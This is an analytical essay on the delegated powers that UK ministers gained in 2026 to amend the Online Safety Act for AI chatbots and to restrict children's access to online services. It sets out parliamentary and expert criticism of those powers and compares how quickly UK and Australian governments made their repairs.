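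The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets ministers amend "any provision" of the Online Safety Act to reduce the risks from illegal AI-generated content or from people using AI to commit serious offences. Ministers could change the definitions so that a chatbot with one user and no web access counts as a regulated service. They can also exempt some kinds of AI service and give Ofcom new powers over others. But they can't change section 234 of the Online Safety Act, which defines "harm".

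The *Children’s Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026* lets ministers make regulations requiring companies to prevent or restrict children's access to "specified internet services", or to particular features of them. The purpose must be to protect children from a risk of harm, but the harm doesn't have to be illegal. Ministers choose the services, the features and the age limit. The Act's examples include daily time limits, curfews, and restrictions on livestreaming and contact with strangers. The regulations can amend other Acts, but only to make changes that follow from the new restrictions.

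This power extends well beyond social media. Ministers could use it to keep under-16s off AI companions or to turn off an assistant's memory for children, without first deciding whether either is a user-to-user service.

Neither power clearly lets ministers require better answers. The AI power wouldn't cover advice that is dangerous but legal, as advice on hiding an eating disorder might be. Under the children's power, ministers could limit children's access to an assistant that gave such advice, but they probably couldn't require the company to train its model to respond well. Woods predicted a similar gap in *UK Seeks More Powers Under Online Safety Act to Tackle AI Harms* (Yan, 2026). She told Yan that a chatbot rule had to concern crime to fit into a crime bill, although chatbots also raise problems of mental health and addiction, so the result would be "a partial solution".

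### The objections to these powers

A power to change an Act of Parliament by regulation is called a Henry VIII power, after the king who ruled partly by proclamation. Both Houses of Parliament must approve regulations made under either of the new powers, but neither House can amend them. For example, MPs who agreed with an under-16 limit but wanted Pinterest left out would have to accept or reject the regulations as a whole.

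Some members of the House of Lords criticised the AI power. Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026) records a peer with no party affiliation complaining of "Henry VIII powers, to the power of 10", and of regulations that had arrived without proper explanations or any assessment of their likely effects. A week later, according to Parallel Parliament, a Conservative speaker called the power "the mother of all Henry VIII powers" and said that parliamentarians would "have no say". They will have a vote, but Parliament almost never rejects regulations, so the claim is only a slight exaggeration.

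The most careful criticism came from two researchers at the Hansard Society, which studies how Parliament works. England and Fox (2026), in *Last-minute powers and limited scrutiny*, examined both powers in March, when they were still proposals. Their main objections were these:

- **Breadth.** The government said it only wanted to extend existing duties to chatbots, but a court will look at the wording of the power. Jonathan Hall, who reviews terrorism law for the government, warned that ministers could create offences for users as well as companies, such as possessing an AI tool that makes illegal content. The final Act doesn't expressly prevent this.
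- **Timing.** The government added the AI power after the House of Commons had finished its detailed work on the bill, and the children's power even later. MPs had only one brief opportunity to consider each.
- **Legal risk.** British courts can't strike down an Act of Parliament, but they can strike down regulations that go beyond a minister's powers or breach human rights. A lawsuit could delay the rules and lose the time that the power was supposed to save.

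The House of Lords committee that examines such powers, the Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform Committee, reported on the Crime and Policing Bill in September 2025, almost six months before the government proposed the AI power. Its *33rd Report* (2025) therefore could not consider that power. England and Fox cite the committee's general position that a Henry VIII power needs a clear and compelling justification. The AI power repeatedly uses the word "includes", and the committee has warned that when an Act lists what a power "includes", ministers may also do things that are not on the list.

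The government defended the AI power in its *Delegated powers memorandum* (2026). It wanted to act quickly without "waiting for another suitable bill", and it couldn't put detailed duties in this one because it hadn't yet consulted on them. It considered the power "appropriately constrained and predictable" because ministers could use it only against illegal content and crime. Elena Martellozzo, a criminologist who spoke to Yan, also thought this limit kept the power from being open-ended.

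England and Fox reply that a government that hasn't settled its policy should finish consulting and then introduce a bill. They note that the government's own guidance to officials discourages using delegated powers merely to make up for unfinished policy work. This seems right for deciding which services a law should cover, which is among its most important choices. The argument is less convincing for details such as whether a curfew starts at 9 or 10 p.m., which few people would want Parliament to debate at length.

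The children's power became more constrained before Parliament passed it. DLA Piper (2026) describes the final version as a compromise, with a clearer commitment to act and more procedural safeguards. Ministers must consider the responses to the national consultation and how children of different ages use a service. Ofcom must publish any advice they request from it. The Act also required ministers to give Parliament a timetable within three months, with the first regulations to follow within a year of that.

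A neighbouring section shows how narrow such a power can be. Children in the UK can consent to an online service's use of their data from the age of 13. Ministers may now change that age, but only to one between 13 and 16. Parliament has in effect approved every possible outcome in advance, which it hasn't done for "specified internet services".

Some critics object to repeated repairs altogether. The Open Rights Group's *Online harms* quotes James Baker, one of the group's managers, as saying the government was "playing whack-a-mole" with individual harms and features while ignoring the power of large technology companies. Yan reports another worry, that companies will find it easier to lobby a few ministers than hundreds of MPs. Australia needed no new Act to reverse its position on exempting YouTube, which shows how much can depend on one minister.

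### How long repairs have taken

The argument for amending powers depends heavily on speed, and there are now a few cases to compare.

| Repair | Starting point | Progress by December 2026 | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| **UK: chatbots outside the Online Safety Act** | Ofcom's letter, November 2024 | Consultation opened 8 December 2026 | 25 months, with no rules yet |
| **UK: social media age limit** | Consultation opened, March 2026 | Regulations laid before Parliament 8 December 2026 | 9 months, and nearly 15 until they take effect |
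| **Australia: exemptions from the minimum age** | Act passed, late 2024 | Rules made July 2025 | About 8 months |
| **Australia: feature test** | First rules, July 2025 | New rules March 2026 | About 8 months |

The UK has still not closed its chatbot gap. According to DCMS, the consultation on how to use the AI power ends on 26 January 2027, and the government will lay regulations before Parliament later that year. Because it will not lay them by 31 December 2026, the Crime and Policing Act requires it to give Parliament a progress report by that date. Once the regulations are made, Ofcom may need time to write guidance, and companies may need time to comply.

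Parliament caused little of this delay. The government proposed the AI power in March 2026, about 16 months after Ofcom's letter. Parliament approved it within two months, and the government then took more than seven months to open its consultation. The lack of a suitable bill doesn't explain the first 16 months well either, because the Crime and Policing Bill had been before Parliament since early 2025.

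It may be unfair to count from Ofcom's letter, which explained how the Act applied to chatbots and didn't ask for a change in the law. In *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (2026), the two ministers wrote that the government had identified the Act's "uneven application" to AI through later work with Ofcom. If we count from the Grok scandal in January 2026, fixing the Act has taken 11 months so far, which is still longer than either Australian change took.

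The same government moved faster on the British age limit for social media. It announced the policy on 15 June, according to DSIT's *Social media to be banned for under-16s in landmark government move* (2026), and had regulations ready less than six months later. DCMS plans another set by May 2027. The government had the power to act on both social media and chatbots, but it had a clear and popular policy only on social media. For chatbots, it is still asking which services to cover and what to require of them.

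England and Fox argue that a short bill on a single subject can also pass within weeks, or even days if necessary. If so, a power to amend saves less time than ministers suggest, because most of the time goes into writing the policy. The power is more useful for the third or fourth correction to a law, when the policy is settled and Parliament has lost interest.

Australia's changes were quicker partly because they were easier. Its ministers added exemptions and then an extra condition, which can only remove services from the minimum age law. The UK wants to impose new duties on companies that it has never regulated, which requires more consultation. The feature test was also a small change, since it altered none of eSafety's published conclusions. Australia passed another Act when it wanted a general law that would cover chatbots, and companies probably won't have to comply with that Act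 until late 2027.

AI assistants can change a lot even in eight months. A company can add memory, group chats or a feed in a single update, while ministers are still consulting on the version that children used last year. Neither British power includes a duty to review the rules once ministers have made them. Ohm expected an out-of-date law to make legislators reconsider it, but if ministers can amend the law on their own, legislators may reasonably assume that ministers are already reviewing it.
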